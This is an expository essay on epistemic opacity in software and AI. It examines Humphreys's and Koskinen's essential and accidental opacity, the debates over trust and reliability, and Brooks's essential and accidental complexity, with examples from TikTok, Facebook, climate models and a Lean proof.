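# Essential and accidental opacity in software and AI systems, and what they mean for explanation and teaching

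## What it means for a software system to be opaque

A software system is opaque to someone who does not know what they need to know about how it works. The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys gave the usual definition in 2009, while writing about computer simulations in fields such as high-energy physics. The idea has since spread to artificial intelligence, where people more often call it the "black box problem". It applies just as well to a payroll program, a credit-scoring system or a social media feed.

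Suppose TikTok, the short-video app, shows a person a clip about restoring old knives, and the person wonders why. According to TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022), the viewer can open the share panel and tap a question mark labelled "Why this video" to see some reasons. These may concern the viewer's own likes, comments and searches, the accounts they follow, or what is recent or popular in their region.

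Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, checked such reasons with automated accounts whose behaviour they controlled. One account had never posted a comment, yet for 34% of the videos TikTok recommended to it, the reasons given included "You commented on similar videos". The researchers could spot the error because they knew everything the account had done. An ordinary viewer who comments now and then, and keeps no record of it, would probably have believed the message.

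So the viewer has an answer, and it may be false. Even a true one would cover only part of what they might want to know:

- Which data did the app use? YouTube names watch history, searches, subscriptions, likes, dislikes and survey answers among the main signals for its own recommendations, so a viewer there knows roughly what goes in.
- Which rule turned the data into a choice? Some rules are simple. The code that X (formerly Twitter) published in early 2026 filters out posts more than a day old, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).
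- Whose aim does the choice serve? TikTok describes its goal as relevant and entertaining content. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, write that the systems behind such feeds also pursue the economic and political objectives of the platform.
- Which calculation put this clip ahead of the next one, for this person, at this moment? Neither TikTok's button nor YouTube's help page goes into that.

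### Opaque to whom, and for which question

Humphreys defines a process as opaque to a particular knower at a particular time if the knower does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, concludes from this definition that no system is opaque in itself, because opacity is a relation between a system and a knower.

A software system can be opaque to the person it affects but not to the people who run it. In *Deep opacity and AI*, Müller (2025) gives the example of a bank that declines a credit card application and tells the applicant only that "the system has decided", although the bank could find out the reasons if it wanted to. Researchers also often rely on instruments they could not explain, as Koskinen (2023) observes in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, and this is acceptable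 as long as the people who designed and built the instruments understand them.

A software system can also be opaque to the engineers who work on it. In March 2022, two veteran Facebook engineers testified in a lawsuit over the company's mishandling of user data. The Intercept (2022) reported from the transcript that a court-appointed expert asked what personal data some 55 of Facebook's subsystems might hold, and the engineers could not say. Eugene Zarashaw, an engineering director, doubted that any single person could, and thought that even a team would need significant effort. Meta, Facebook's parent company, replied that it was no surprise for one engineer not to know where all user data was stored.

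These people could read the code and explain what a given piece of it did, but the system was opaque to them when the question was a user's seemingly simple "which data do you hold about me?" Zarashaw's answer also suggests that the knower need not be an individual, since a team may be able to assemble what none of its members knows.

A company can also update a system under the same name and icon, so that an input produces a different output today than it did last month. *Update Opacity* (2026) treats this as a distinct form of opacity that arises when users lack access to what changed. A viewer who had worked out how their feed behaved may have to start again because their knowledge is out of date.

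Greif notes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that some authors instead treat opacity as a property of the AI system itself. Greif also discusses Claus Beisbart's definition, which falls between these two uses. Beisbart calls a process opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This is a reasonable shorthand when all humans are in the same position, but it doesn't help with the bank or Facebook, where what matters is that some people know and others do not.

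Definitions of opacity also differ on what a person must lack for a system to be opaque to them. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) defines a system as opaque to a person to the extent that the person is not in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its outcomes. This makes opacity a matter of degree, which seems right, since someone may understand how a system produces some outcomes but not others. Under this definition, however, a program is not opaque to an engineer who could open the file and see what it does but never has. Humphreys's wording counts it as opaque, because the engineer does not in fact know what it does. His wording has the advantage of separating whether someone is ignorant from what it would take to end the ignorance.

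### Relevant elements

Humphreys did not explain the phrase "epistemically relevant element", but Zednik does. An element can be a step in turning inputs into outputs, or a momentary change in the system's state. It is relevant when the person can cite it to explain another element or the system's output. Relevant elements may be physical (the magnetisation of a piece of hardware) or mathematical (a value in a formula), and they may even be reasons. In plain terms, a relevant element is a step, value, rule or reason that someone must know to answer their question.

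Different people therefore need different elements from the same system. Zednik's example is software that estimates the risk of lending to an applicant:

| Person | What they need to know | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bank teller | Dates of birth go in as year, month, day | The output is meaningless |
| Back-office employee | An output of 0.794 means fairly high risk | The employee cannot decide the case properly |
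| Applicant | Which factors contributed to the decision | The applicant may be unable to use a legal right to an explanation |
| Regulator | Whether the software links a foreign birthplace with high risk | Discrimination goes unnoticed |
| Software engineer | Which internal variables lead from input to output | The engineer cannot change the behaviour efficiently |

Nobody in the table needs to know everything about the software, and several of them do not need to look inside it. The regulator, for example, is asking about people and birthplaces, and about whether the software has picked up a connection between them. Zednik describes this as looking out at the world in which the system learned and operates.

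A coarse fact about a system is often enough for a person's purpose. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* gives the example of a volume switch, where a person can understand that the sound changes in proportion to the position of the switch without knowing the mechanism that connects the two. For someone who wants the music quieter, the relevant element is this proportion, whereas for someone repairing the amplifier it is the wiring.

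If relevance depends on the question, a company could make any system "transparent" by choosing an easy question on the user's behalf. "This video is popular in your country", another of the reasons that Mousavi and colleagues found on TikTok, may well be true, but it hardly answers what the viewer of the knife video was wondering. Greif concedes that in many cases no universal standard settles what counts as relevant. The sensible reply is that the person asking fixes the question, not the company. This does not entirely solve the problem, because people do not always know in advance which facts will matter to them. Someone who asks only which data an app used may later discover that their real concern was the app's aim.

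### Code, models and training

A handful of technical terms are needed to say where relevant elements can be found.

An algorithm is a finite sequence of unambiguous steps for computing something, such as a list of videos sorted by date. Programmers write these steps as source code, which is text in a programming language that people can read and a computer can carry out. The same algorithm can be written in source code in many different ways. In everyday speech, "the algorithm" has come to mean everything that decides what appears in a feed.

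In ordinary software, programmers write the rules themselves. A trained model is a program in which numbers, called parameters, determine how inputs become outputs, and an automatic procedure called training sets those numbers to fit data. Typically, the computer runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error, and repeats this a very large number of times. For a video app, the examples might be past viewings, and the desired output whether the viewer watched to the end. Engineers choose the type of model, the training procedure and the data, but they do not normally choose the final parameter values, and nobody writes a rule such as "people who watch knife videos like clock repair".

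"Parameter" has other senses that cause confusion. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose in plain language the main parameters of their recommendations, meaning criteria such as what a user has watched. Programmers also use the word for values they set by hand. Bekavac and Mayer cite a factor of 0.75 in X's code that lowers the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow.

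A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or school exercises, for a particular user. Most large ones combine hand-written code with trained models, so reading the code reveals only part of how they work. When X published code for its feed in January 2026, it left out the trained model that the code depends on. Ruggero Lazzaroni, a researcher at the University of Graz who simulates social media platforms, told Engadget that this made it impossible to reproduce the system. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, argued in Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* that earlier versions of the code had shown certain political preferences openly, but that such preferences are now inside the model, where a reader of the code will not find them.

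Also publishing the parameters would help only some people. Developers usually have access to all the values, as Zednik notes, and are often the first to ask for further explanation. A complete list of numbers can still lack the element that answers the question.

### Transparency, interpretability, explanation and understanding

Four words turn up constantly in discussions of opacity, and people often swap one for another. It pays to keep them apart.

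Transparency means that somebody can inspect the code, the data, the parameters or the records of how people made the system. Interpretability means that a person can follow how the system works. A feed that shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, is interpretable to almost anyone. An explanation answers someone's question about why this happened, why something else did not, or what would happen if the input changed. Understanding is what the person can do afterwards, such as predicting what the feed will show after they clear their watch history, noticing a mistake, or contesting a decision.

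Access, explanation and understanding can each occur without the others. TikTok's button offers explanations without access, and Mousavi and colleagues found that many of these explanations did not match what the accounts had done. The X repository that Bekavac and Mayer audited, which predates the January 2026 release, gives access to roughly 615,000 lines of code, far too many to read from end to end. The owner of the volume switch has some understanding without any access.

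The literature does not define these terms consistently. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions on interpretability and explainability alone: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain its outputs, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that the two words mean the same thing. Practitioners also disagree. Of 15 people interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven thought the terms were interchangeable, and ten thought interpretability concerned the model's inner workings. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) separates the terms strictly, reserving "interpretable" for models whose decision process developers and domain experts can understand directly, and "explainable" for black-box models that come with a second, approximate model or a ranking of the inputs by importance.

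"Transparency" is probably the most misleading of the four terms. For Zednik, it is the opposite of opacity, and a person achieves it by coming to know the relevant elements. In company announcements, it tends to mean that the company has released something. A platform can therefore be transparent in the company's sense but still opaque, in Humphreys's sense, to every member of the public.

Zhong cautions that showing people information about a model does not by itself make them understand, and that observing them is how to find out whether they do. Two people can look at the same display and interpret it differently.

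### Why the source of opacity matters

The remedy for a system's opacity depends on where the opacity comes from. The bank in Müller's example withholds its reasons, so the remedy is disclosure. If a customer receives the full scoring formula but cannot read it, the problem is what Jenna Burrell called "technical illiteracy" in 2016, and the remedy is teaching. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) contrasts this lack of skill with systems that no human, whether user or developer, may be able to understand. Disclosure and teaching will not make such a system understandable, so people who depend on it need something else, perhaps evidence that its results are reliable or a simpler system.

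A remedy aimed at the wrong source of opacity is wasted. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that neural networks (a common type of trained model) are increasingly making the decisions about X's feed, so the company's own engineers are less able to understand them. If he is right, much of the feed would remain unexplained even if X released everything, and campaigners who sought only disclosure would gain less than they hoped.

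Disclosure and training do not remedy every real case of opacity. Facebook's engineers were not hiding the location of user data from one another, and they hardly lacked training. By Zarashaw's account, the company rarely produced diagrams or documents showing what data flowed where, and the code often served as its own documentation. Somebody had to find out where the data was before anyone could disclose it. The distinction between essential and accidental opacity is meant to settle questions such as whether a system like this is beyond human grasp or merely badly kept.

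## Koskinen's distinction between essential and accidental opacity

Facebook's engineers could probably have traced where user data went, given enough people and time. Humphreys wanted a separate term for cases where no amount of either would be enough. He had in mind computer simulations, which calculate step by step how something such as the climate changes. In 2004 he wrote that most of the steps in many simulations "are not open to direct inspection and verification", as quoted in Beisbart's *Opacity thought through* (2021).

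In 2009 he added a stronger definition to the ordinary one. A process is essentially opaque to a person, X, if it is impossible for X to know all of its relevant elements "given the nature of X". Anything essentially opaque to a person is therefore also opaque to them in the ordinary sense. San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* that ordinary opacity depends on a person's state of knowledge, which can improve, whereas essential opacity depends only on their capacities.

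The word "all" matters because a process can be essentially opaque even if each step is understandable on its own. A person could check any single multiplication in a climate simulation with a pencil, but could never get through all of them.

Koskinen calls opacity that is not essential "accidental". Accidental opacity can be remedied because "X can learn". She then applies the distinction to AI systems that scientists use to produce results, such as image classifiers. She holds that many of these systems are essentially opaque to everyone, including their developers, because their calculations are too fast and too complex for humans to follow.

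### Trust in people and reliance on instruments

Koskinen's concern is what happens to scientific collaboration when nobody understands an instrument. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Much research is too large for one person to check, so scientists depend on colleagues' work that they could not verify themselves.
2. This dependence is acceptable only if scientists have good grounds to trust those colleagues, and only someone who can answer for their choices is a candidate for trust.
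3. Scientists may use an instrument they do not understand, provided that someone they trust does understand it and takes responsibility for it.
4. Nobody fully understands an essentially opaque AI system.
5. When scientists use such a system to support a conclusion, there is therefore nobody they can rationally trust to know how it works.

This draws on a contrast between trust and reliance that goes back to the philosopher Annette Baier. On this view, we trust people, who can betray us, but merely rely on things, which can only disappoint us. When we cross a bridge, we trust its engineers and builders and rely on the bridge.

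Trust also covers decisions that the facts do not settle. A team that screens images for signs of disease has to decide how many false alarms to accept to miss fewer cases, and its colleagues have to trust that it decided acceptably. A trained classifier can embody a trade-off like this without anyone having knowingly made it.

On this view, accidental opacity is not a problem, because the people who understand an instrument can explain it to a colleague if a result looks odd.

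As an example of how classifiers can fail, Koskinen describes a small, garish printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed. When the patch is in a picture, image classifiers label the picture a toaster, almost regardless of what else is in it, and it is not entirely clear why. A scientist would notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but a less absurd mistake might end up in the results unnoticed.

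Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no account of scientific knowledge that fits both the need for trust and the way scientists now work. She does not tell scientists to stop using AI, and she sees no problem when an AI system only suggests a hypothesis that researchers then test by other means.

### Testing in place of understanding

The obvious reply is that people can test an instrument they do not understand. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, had already turned this thought into a theory called computational reliabilism. It adapts an older view in philosophy, on which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs. Scientists may believe the results of an opaque simulation, on this account, if they have good evidence that the simulation is reliable. The evidence can come from four sources:

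- verification and validation, which means checking that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match the world
- robustness analysis, which means checking whether a result survives changes to the model
- the record of earlier successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts in the field

*Beyond transparency* (2025) later presents computational reliabilism as an "externalist" theory of algorithms in general, meaning that factors the believer cannot inspect can justify a belief. *From understanding to justifying* applies it to forensic AI and accepts occasional errors and misclassifications as long as the algorithm is reliable overall. This is reasonable as a policy, but it may not satisfy a defendant whose case is one of the errors.

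Koskinen agrees that Durán and Formanek describe current practice well. She objects that they do not separate trust from reliance or address who is responsible. A classifier cannot be held responsible for its outputs, no matter how many tests it passes.

That fairly describes what computational reliabilism leaves out, but it does not show that the gap is hard to fill. Scientists can trust the people who design and run the tests. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, makes essentially this point with AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody understands everything the network learned during training. For Ortmann, what matters is whether researchers have convincingly shown that it is reliable for the use in question, and whether those researchers are trustworthy.

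This keeps much of Koskinen's account. Colleagues can still trust an accountable person, who vouches for a test instead of a mechanism. It seems to be a counterexample to the claim that essential opacity always breaks the network of trust.

AlphaFold2 is a favourable case, however, because laboratories can check its predictions by measuring a protein's structure independently, for instance with X-ray crystallography. Suppose instead that historians use a model to sort a million old newspaper articles by whether they are hostile to immigrants. The historians can only check the results against other people's judgements, and those people may disagree because their values differ. A high score would show that the model agrees with the people chosen for the comparison, so Koskinen's worry about hidden value decisions still applies.

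Reliability also depends on the test conditions. A classifier might do well on thousands of ordinary photographs but fail on one that contains Brown's patch.

### What a responsible person has to know

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, first objects to the scope of the argument. Much of the AI in science consists of models such as linear regressions and decision trees. He regards these models as fully explainable to the scientists who use them, so Koskinen's problem does not arise in those cases.

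For opaque models, Peters distinguishes two senses of taking responsibility for a system. In the sense he attributes to Koskinen, a person must know all the relevant elements of the calculation. In the weaker sense he prefers, the person must be able to design, monitor and control the system so that it follows accepted procedures and is reliable.

Peters gives two examples against the stronger sense. Parents do not know everything that goes on in their three-year-old son's brain, but they are responsible for the damage he does. Researchers do not fully know their own minds either, as Koskinen herself says, so if responsibility required complete knowledge of the inner process, nobody could take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's view would let companies deny responsibility for harmful systems because the systems are opaque.

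Koskinen responded later in 2024, and Peters (2024) quotes her at length in his rejoinder in *Living with Uncertainty*. She separates moral and legal responsibility from "informed epistemic responsibility", which is roughly the ability to vouch for how a result came about. Developers can be morally, and sometimes legally, responsible for a tool precisely when they have built something they cannot vouch for. This answers the example of the child, since parents who pay for a broken window do not thereby know why their son threw the ball. It also leaves companies with little excuse. Peters replies that developers would still escape epistemic responsibility, which they ought to bear because they choose the data, the training and the tests.

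In response to the harder example of the researcher, Koskinen argues that scientists do not offer their mental processes as evidence. A mathematician may have no idea how a proof came to her, but other mathematicians can check the proof. When a classifier sorts a large data set, there may be no separate justification of this kind. Koskinen therefore requires that somebody be able, on request, to describe the basis of the classifications and explain the criteria for individual ones. In her view, a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the fact, does not meet this requirement.

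Peters replies with the example of a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She can point to plaques in a particular region, mention her training on thousands of scans, and cite her record of accuracy. He asks why colleagues who accept this from her should not accept highlighted image regions, details of the training and measured accuracy from a model. Developers can also test whether the highlighted regions matter, for example by masking them and checking whether the model's performance drops. He concedes that no single method is foolproof, and denies having said that reliability alone is enough. Among other things, he wants scientific experts to help design the model, and he wants its explanations to be sufficiently faithful to what it does.

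Peters is right that "all the relevant elements" is too strong a requirement if it means every cause of an output, since the neuroradiologist could not meet it either. But colleagues can ask her why she ruled out another disease and hold her to that answer when she reads the next scan. Peters accepts that researchers can bring their future behaviour into line with their explanations and that current explanation systems cannot, and he expects developers to make the corrections instead. His examples do not settle whether developers can do this well enough, which is an empirical question.

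Much of the disagreement is over what a colleague needs to know to check a classification. A network whose arithmetic nobody can follow is not opaque for that purpose if highlighted regions and a good test record are enough, but it probably is if the colleague needs the criteria behind each decision.

### How sharp the line is

The definition of essential opacity also depends on what "impossible" means. Durán and Formanek observe that a person could check every step of a simulation without logical contradiction, so nothing would be essentially opaque if "impossible" meant logically impossible. They settle on a common-sense reading, under which something is impossible if human beings cannot do it with finite time, space and mental capacity. They also divide knowing the steps into having access to them and being able to survey them, which means checking them all in a finite time.

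Someone who checked one multiplication per second without stopping would need almost 32 years to check a billion, a fairly modest number for a program that labels a photograph. The largest supercomputers perform more than a billion billion operations per second. At the same rate of checking, all eight billion people on Earth would need about four years to check one second of that work. One person can clearly check a thousand multiplications and clearly can't check a billion billion, but no particular number marks the boundary.

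The count also depends on what a step is. Beisbart sees a dilemma for Humphreys. If the steps of a climate simulation are large, such as the state of the model at a given time, they seem relevant, but a scientist can learn about them fairly easily. If the steps are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition is relevant. Beisbart thinks Durán and Formanek escape the dilemma, because nobody can check the whole simulation by hand, however it is divided into steps. He still finds their account too narrow, because a person may want to understand why an outcome arose, and checking the calculations does not explain that.

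San Pedro argues that opacity comes in degrees and that people can lower it, using the example of a swinging pendulum. If θ is the pendulum's angle, L its length and g the acceleration due to gravity, its motion obeys

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0.

For swings of any size, this equation has no solution in simple functions such as sines and cosines, so scientists typically have a computer approximate the motion in many small steps. For small swings, though, sin θ is very close to θ (at 10 degrees the two differ by about half a percent, with angles in radians). Putting θ in place of sin θ gives an equation that a student can solve on paper. If the pendulum starts at rest at angle θ₀, the solution is

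θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) t).

Expert knowledge has replaced a long calculation with one line that a person can follow. San Pedro objects that the opacity may only have moved into the expertise. The objection has some force, because someone who does not know why sin θ is close to θ for small θ has exchanged one thing they take on faith for another. The simple formula also works only for small swings and is badly wrong for large ones.

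In San Pedro's account, essential opacity sets a lower limit. A person can reduce the opacity of a process by learning or by simplifying the process, but their capacities may stop them from reducing it to zero. This seems a good way to fit a matter of degree into a yes-or-no definition, but the yes-or-no answer is not very informative. A process with one unknowable step in a million and a process with no knowable steps are both essentially opaque, although the difference between them matters a great deal for most purposes.

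### One person, a group, or people with tools

Humphreys thought that simulations were opaque to groups of people as well as to individuals, and Koskinen agrees. Still, it matters whether the knower is one person or a group. A thousand people could check the billion multiplications in under twelve days and confirm that the classifier's arithmetic was correct, but they might still have no idea why it reported a toaster. Adding people helps with a question that divides into small pieces, but much less with one that requires somebody to put the pieces together.

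Zakharova goes further and, drawing on the philosopher Alexander Bird, treats scientific knowledge as irreducibly social, so that science as a whole can know something that no individual scientist knows. The principles that AlphaFold implicitly uses can then be scientific knowledge even if they are opaque to every human, as long as they play the right part in the collective work of science. This may be a reasonable way to talk about knowledge, but it would not help a referee who wanted to question someone about a particular prediction.

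The problem of tools came up in mathematics in the 1970s, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to check more than 1,000 configurations in their proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Beisbart recounts the dispute that followed. Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians could not survey the proof, because nobody could check it by hand in a reasonable time. Paul Teller replied that Appel and Haken had surveyed every configuration with a computer's help. If Teller is right, the relevant knower is a mathematician with a computer, and better tools may make something that was essentially opaque to one generation only accidentally opaque to the next.

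Koskinen considers a bolder suggestion, inspired by the philosopher Andy Clark, that a scientist and an opaque AI system might together form a single "extended" knower. Clark notes that people do not normally monitor the workings of their own memory, and sees no reason to demand more of the other parts of an extended mind. Koskinen replies that scientists do demand more. Historians, for example, question recollections because they know how memory fails. Scientists may use a familiar, well-understood instrument without thinking, but they can always stop and work out what it is doing or ask someone who can, which is impossible with an essentially opaque system.

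Her reply seems right. It suggests that a tool that helps people see what happens inside a network extends their capacities, and so may reduce the opacity. Counting the network itself as part of the knower doesn't reduce it, because the knower then includes a part that nobody understands.

### Remedy and cause

Both Humphreys and Koskinen define essential opacity by whether the knower can overcome it. A common restatement distinguishes the two kinds by cause instead, attributing essential opacity to a system's complexity and accidental opacity to human choices such as secrecy. This is an interpretation of Koskinen's distinction, not her definition. She comes closest to it in an endnote, where she mentions a bank that will not reveal how its algorithm assesses loans. She says this kind of opacity need not follow from essential opacity and sets it aside as irrelevant to her argument.

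Other authors do sort opacity by cause. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) reports Burrell's three sources (scale and complexity, technical illiteracy, and corporate or state secrecy) and a simpler division by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Rudin distinguishes models that are black boxes to everyone because they are too complex from those that are black boxes only to people without access because a company owns them. One of her examples is proprietary software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its documentation indicates that it is not especially complex.

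Cause and remedy are separate questions, and crossing them gives four cases:

| Cause | Someone could still find out | Nobody can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | A large program that engineers can break into parts | A large network's calculation |
| Human choices | A trade secret | Records that someone deliberately destroyed |

The two versions of the distinction agree about the trade secret and the network, which are probably the examples most people have in mind. Accidental opacity can still be hard to remove. An applicant cannot learn a bank's secret formula by studying harder, and may need a court to order disclosure. If the formula turns out to be a large network, it will still be opaque after disclosure, for a different reason.

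Koskinen's two terms do not cover opacity that is permanent only because the evidence has been destroyed. If a lender wipes the file that recorded why it rejected someone, the resulting opacity is not accidental, because nobody can now undo it, even though a human choice caused it. It is not essential in Humphreys's sense either, because any clerk could have read the file the day before.

Using a network is usually a human choice, too. Peters cites Rudin's view that complex classifiers often perform no better than simple ones on structured data with meaningful features. Where that is true, a bank could replace its network with a short list of rules, and its staff could then follow each decision. The old network's calculation would still be just as opaque. The opacity is therefore essential to that network but accidental to how the bank assesses loans.

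The remaining case is the large program, which is opaque because it is complex, and this opacity has a remedy. Julian Newman, whose view Durán and Formanek discuss, holds that well-designed software is not opaque, because its division into modules lets people find and correct errors. He regards opaque simulations as a symptom of poor engineering. Durán and Formanek object that good engineering also hides details on purpose, since a programmer can use a module without seeing inside it. But the programmer can usually open the module and read it, so at least some of this opacity is accidental. It is less certain that anyone can read thousands of modules and then say what the whole program does, and Zarashaw's testimony about Facebook gives reason to doubt it.

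## Complexity as a source of opacity in hand-written software

Well before philosophers took up opacity, programmers were arguing about how much of a program's complexity they could remove. In his 1986 essay *No Silver Bullet*, the computer scientist Fred Brooks divided the difficulty of software into essential and accidental parts, two terms that Koskinen uses with different meanings.

For Brooks, essential difficulty comes from the problem itself. In a payroll program, it includes the tax rules, the types of employee, and what should happen when someone leaves mid-month. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as an awkward programming language or a slow computer. Better tools can reduce the accidental part, but Brooks argued that they cannot reduce the essential part, because the concepts stay the same whichever language the programmer uses.

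If a share *a* of the work is accidental, a tool that removed all of it would leave 1 − *a* of the work, so programmers could work at most 1/(1 − *a*) times faster. This limit is 2 if half the work is accidental and 10 if nine tenths is. In 1995 Brooks put the accidental share at about half or less, and remarked that nobody had claimed it was as large as nine tenths.

In *Against essential and accidental complexity* (2020), the programmer Dan Luu puts the share of accidental complexity in his own daily work "far above" nine tenths. One of his examples is sorting through a large set of server logs, where almost all the effort went into fetching the files and handling their inconsistent formatting. Another is a query on his company's performance data that used about a year of processor time but finished within minutes. Luu estimates that each such query would have occupied about ten Cray-2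 supercomputers in 1986. According to one source, only 27 were ever made.

Nobody in 1986 would have considered attempting that query. Luu's main objection to the limit is that Brooks could only count the difficulties in problems that people of his time thought worth attempting. Luu also doubts that there is a sharp line between essential and accidental difficulty. Brooks accepted that buying a ready-made component could reduce essential difficulty, but he expected little further improvement from programming languages. However, a language may come with the same component built in.

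Luu's percentages are one engineer's impressions, and fetching data probably suits his case better than tax law would. But his examples undermine Brooks's estimate. The weaker claim that the problem sets some minimum level of complexity still seems to hold. A payroll program that leaves out an applicable tax rule is incorrect, whatever tools its programmers used. It is hard to know in advance how low the minimum complexity is for a given program.

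### How complexity differs from opacity

Brooks uses "essential" and "accidental" to classify the work of building software, while Koskinen uses them to classify what someone can know about it. The tax rules in a payroll program are essential in Brooks's sense, but a new clerk can learn them, so their opacity to the clerk is accidental in Koskinen's. Conversely, needless complications can accumulate until nobody can know everything relevant about the program as it stands. That complexity is accidental in Brooks's sense, but studying the program can't remove the opacity, although rewriting it might.

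People worried about the opacity of complex software long before machine learning. According to an essay in Eurozine, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said in 1987 that he did not think anyone could ever properly comprehend a program like Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about 10,000 lines of code. By 2013 the average iPhone app was about five times as long, so length can hardly be the whole explanation. Marvin Minsky, an early AI researcher, had suggested a better one in 1967, that programmers write many small processes that act on one another and can rarely foresee all the details of their interactions.

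### Thirty settings

Suppose a payroll program has thirty on/off settings, which allow 2³⁰ configurations, or about 1.07 billion. If each setting affects only its own part of the payslip, a tester can try each one on and off in sixty checks, which takes a minute at one check per second. If the settings can interact, the tester may need to try every configuration, which would take 34 years at the same speed.

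Now suppose two of the settings interact. An employee earns £1,000, pays £50 into a pension and owes 20% tax. The first setting deducts the pension contribution before the program calculates tax. The second waives tax for anyone whose taxable pay is below £960.

| Pension deducted first | Low earners exempt | Tax | Take-home pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | £200 | £750 |
| On | Off | £190 | £760 |
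| Off | On | £200 | £750 |
| On | On | £0 | £950 |

The first setting alone adds £10, and the second alone adds nothing. Together they add £200, because the pension deduction reduces taxable pay to £950. A tester who changed one setting at a time would miss this combined effect.

The number of checks needed to test a program from outside depends much more on how its settings interact than on how many it has. If thirty on/off settings interact only in pairs, there are 435 pairs with four combinations each, or 1,740 combinations, which take 29 minutes to check at one per second. If they interact in groups of three, there are 32,480 combinations, which take about nine hours. If all thirty may interact, the tester has to try all of the roughly one billion combinations. A program with a thousand settings that do not interact needs only 2,000 checks.

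The sixty checks are enough only for someone who already knows that the settings are independent. The checks cannot establish this, so the tester has to learn it from the code, for example by seeing that the part that prints addresses cannot change the tax calculation. This is probably the correct part of Newman's view that well-designed, modular software is not opaque.

A program can be understandable even when all its settings interact. For example, a program might sound an alarm whenever an odd number of its thirty on/off settings are on. Changing any one setting changes the result, so someone who knows only twenty-nine of them can't predict whether the alarm will sound. But anyone who has read the rule can work out the result for any of the roughly one billion combinations by counting the settings that are on. Interactions become a serious obstacle to understanding when they follow no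 rule much shorter than the program itself.

### Clear at one level, opaque at another

The alarm program is opaque to a person who only tries cases and clear to a person who knows the rule. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, separates three things that a skilled person might know about a program:

- **Functional transparency** is knowledge of the algorithm, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs.
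- **Structural transparency** is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm.
- **Run transparency** is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

Creel argues that each can occur without the others. For example, scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same quantity with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. They understood the algorithm that both packages were supposed to implement, but the code was not clear to them. When they compared the results, they found coding errors that other cosmologists had not noticed.

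In climate models, the algorithm itself can become obscure. Programmers build these models from smaller models of oceans, clouds, ice and vegetation, and often make the parts work together with "kludges", local fixes with no theoretical justification. A programmer may read every fix and still not know what algorithm the whole model now follows. Reading the lines also isn't enough for what Creel calls structural transparency, which requires understanding how the parts together produce the result.

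A program whose algorithm and code are both clear can still be opaque in a particular run. Telescopes carried by high-altitude balloons are exposed to cosmic rays, which can flip a stored 0 to a 1 and corrupt the data. Someone who knew the algorithm and the code perfectly would not find the error in either. A chess program that worked through every possible line of play would also be opaque. Its rule is simple, but the Eurozine essay puts the number of games at about 10¹²⁰, so nobody could follow the run and no computer could finish it.

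Humphreys expected that people who could break a program into acceptable steps would also come to understand its algorithm. Creel's examples count against this. They also mean that the claim "this program is opaque" is incomplete unless it specifies the level.

Creel calls the structural opacity of large climate and cosmology programs "an accidental function of size and accretion", because a similar but smaller program would be easier to understand. She adds that this opacity can be hard to reduce. Her argument depends on whether a smaller program could do the same job, and people often cannot know that until somebody writes one.

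### From 17 million lines to 76,000

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's AI model. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* puts its length at 17,374,215 lines. The code was not written by hand, but like hand-written software it consisted of explicit steps in a programming language rather than parameters learned from data.

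Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a rewritten version (Rubinstein, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). It proved the same statements in about 76,000 lines and passed all of Rubinstein's checks.

At one minute per line and 2,000 hours a year, a mathematician would need about 145 years to read the original and less than eight months to read the short version. Within a week, the short version had shown that the original's length did not put the proof beyond human reach.

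The surplus was hard to see. Jay (2026) reports in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* that volunteers using automatic tools to delete unused code could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Most of the code was in use, and only a rewrite could show that the proof did not need it. In Brooks's terms, over 99% of the length was accidental, which is much closer to Luu's estimate than to Brooks's own. This is only one case, though, and a first draft by an AI system may contain more surplus than a program that people have maintained for years.

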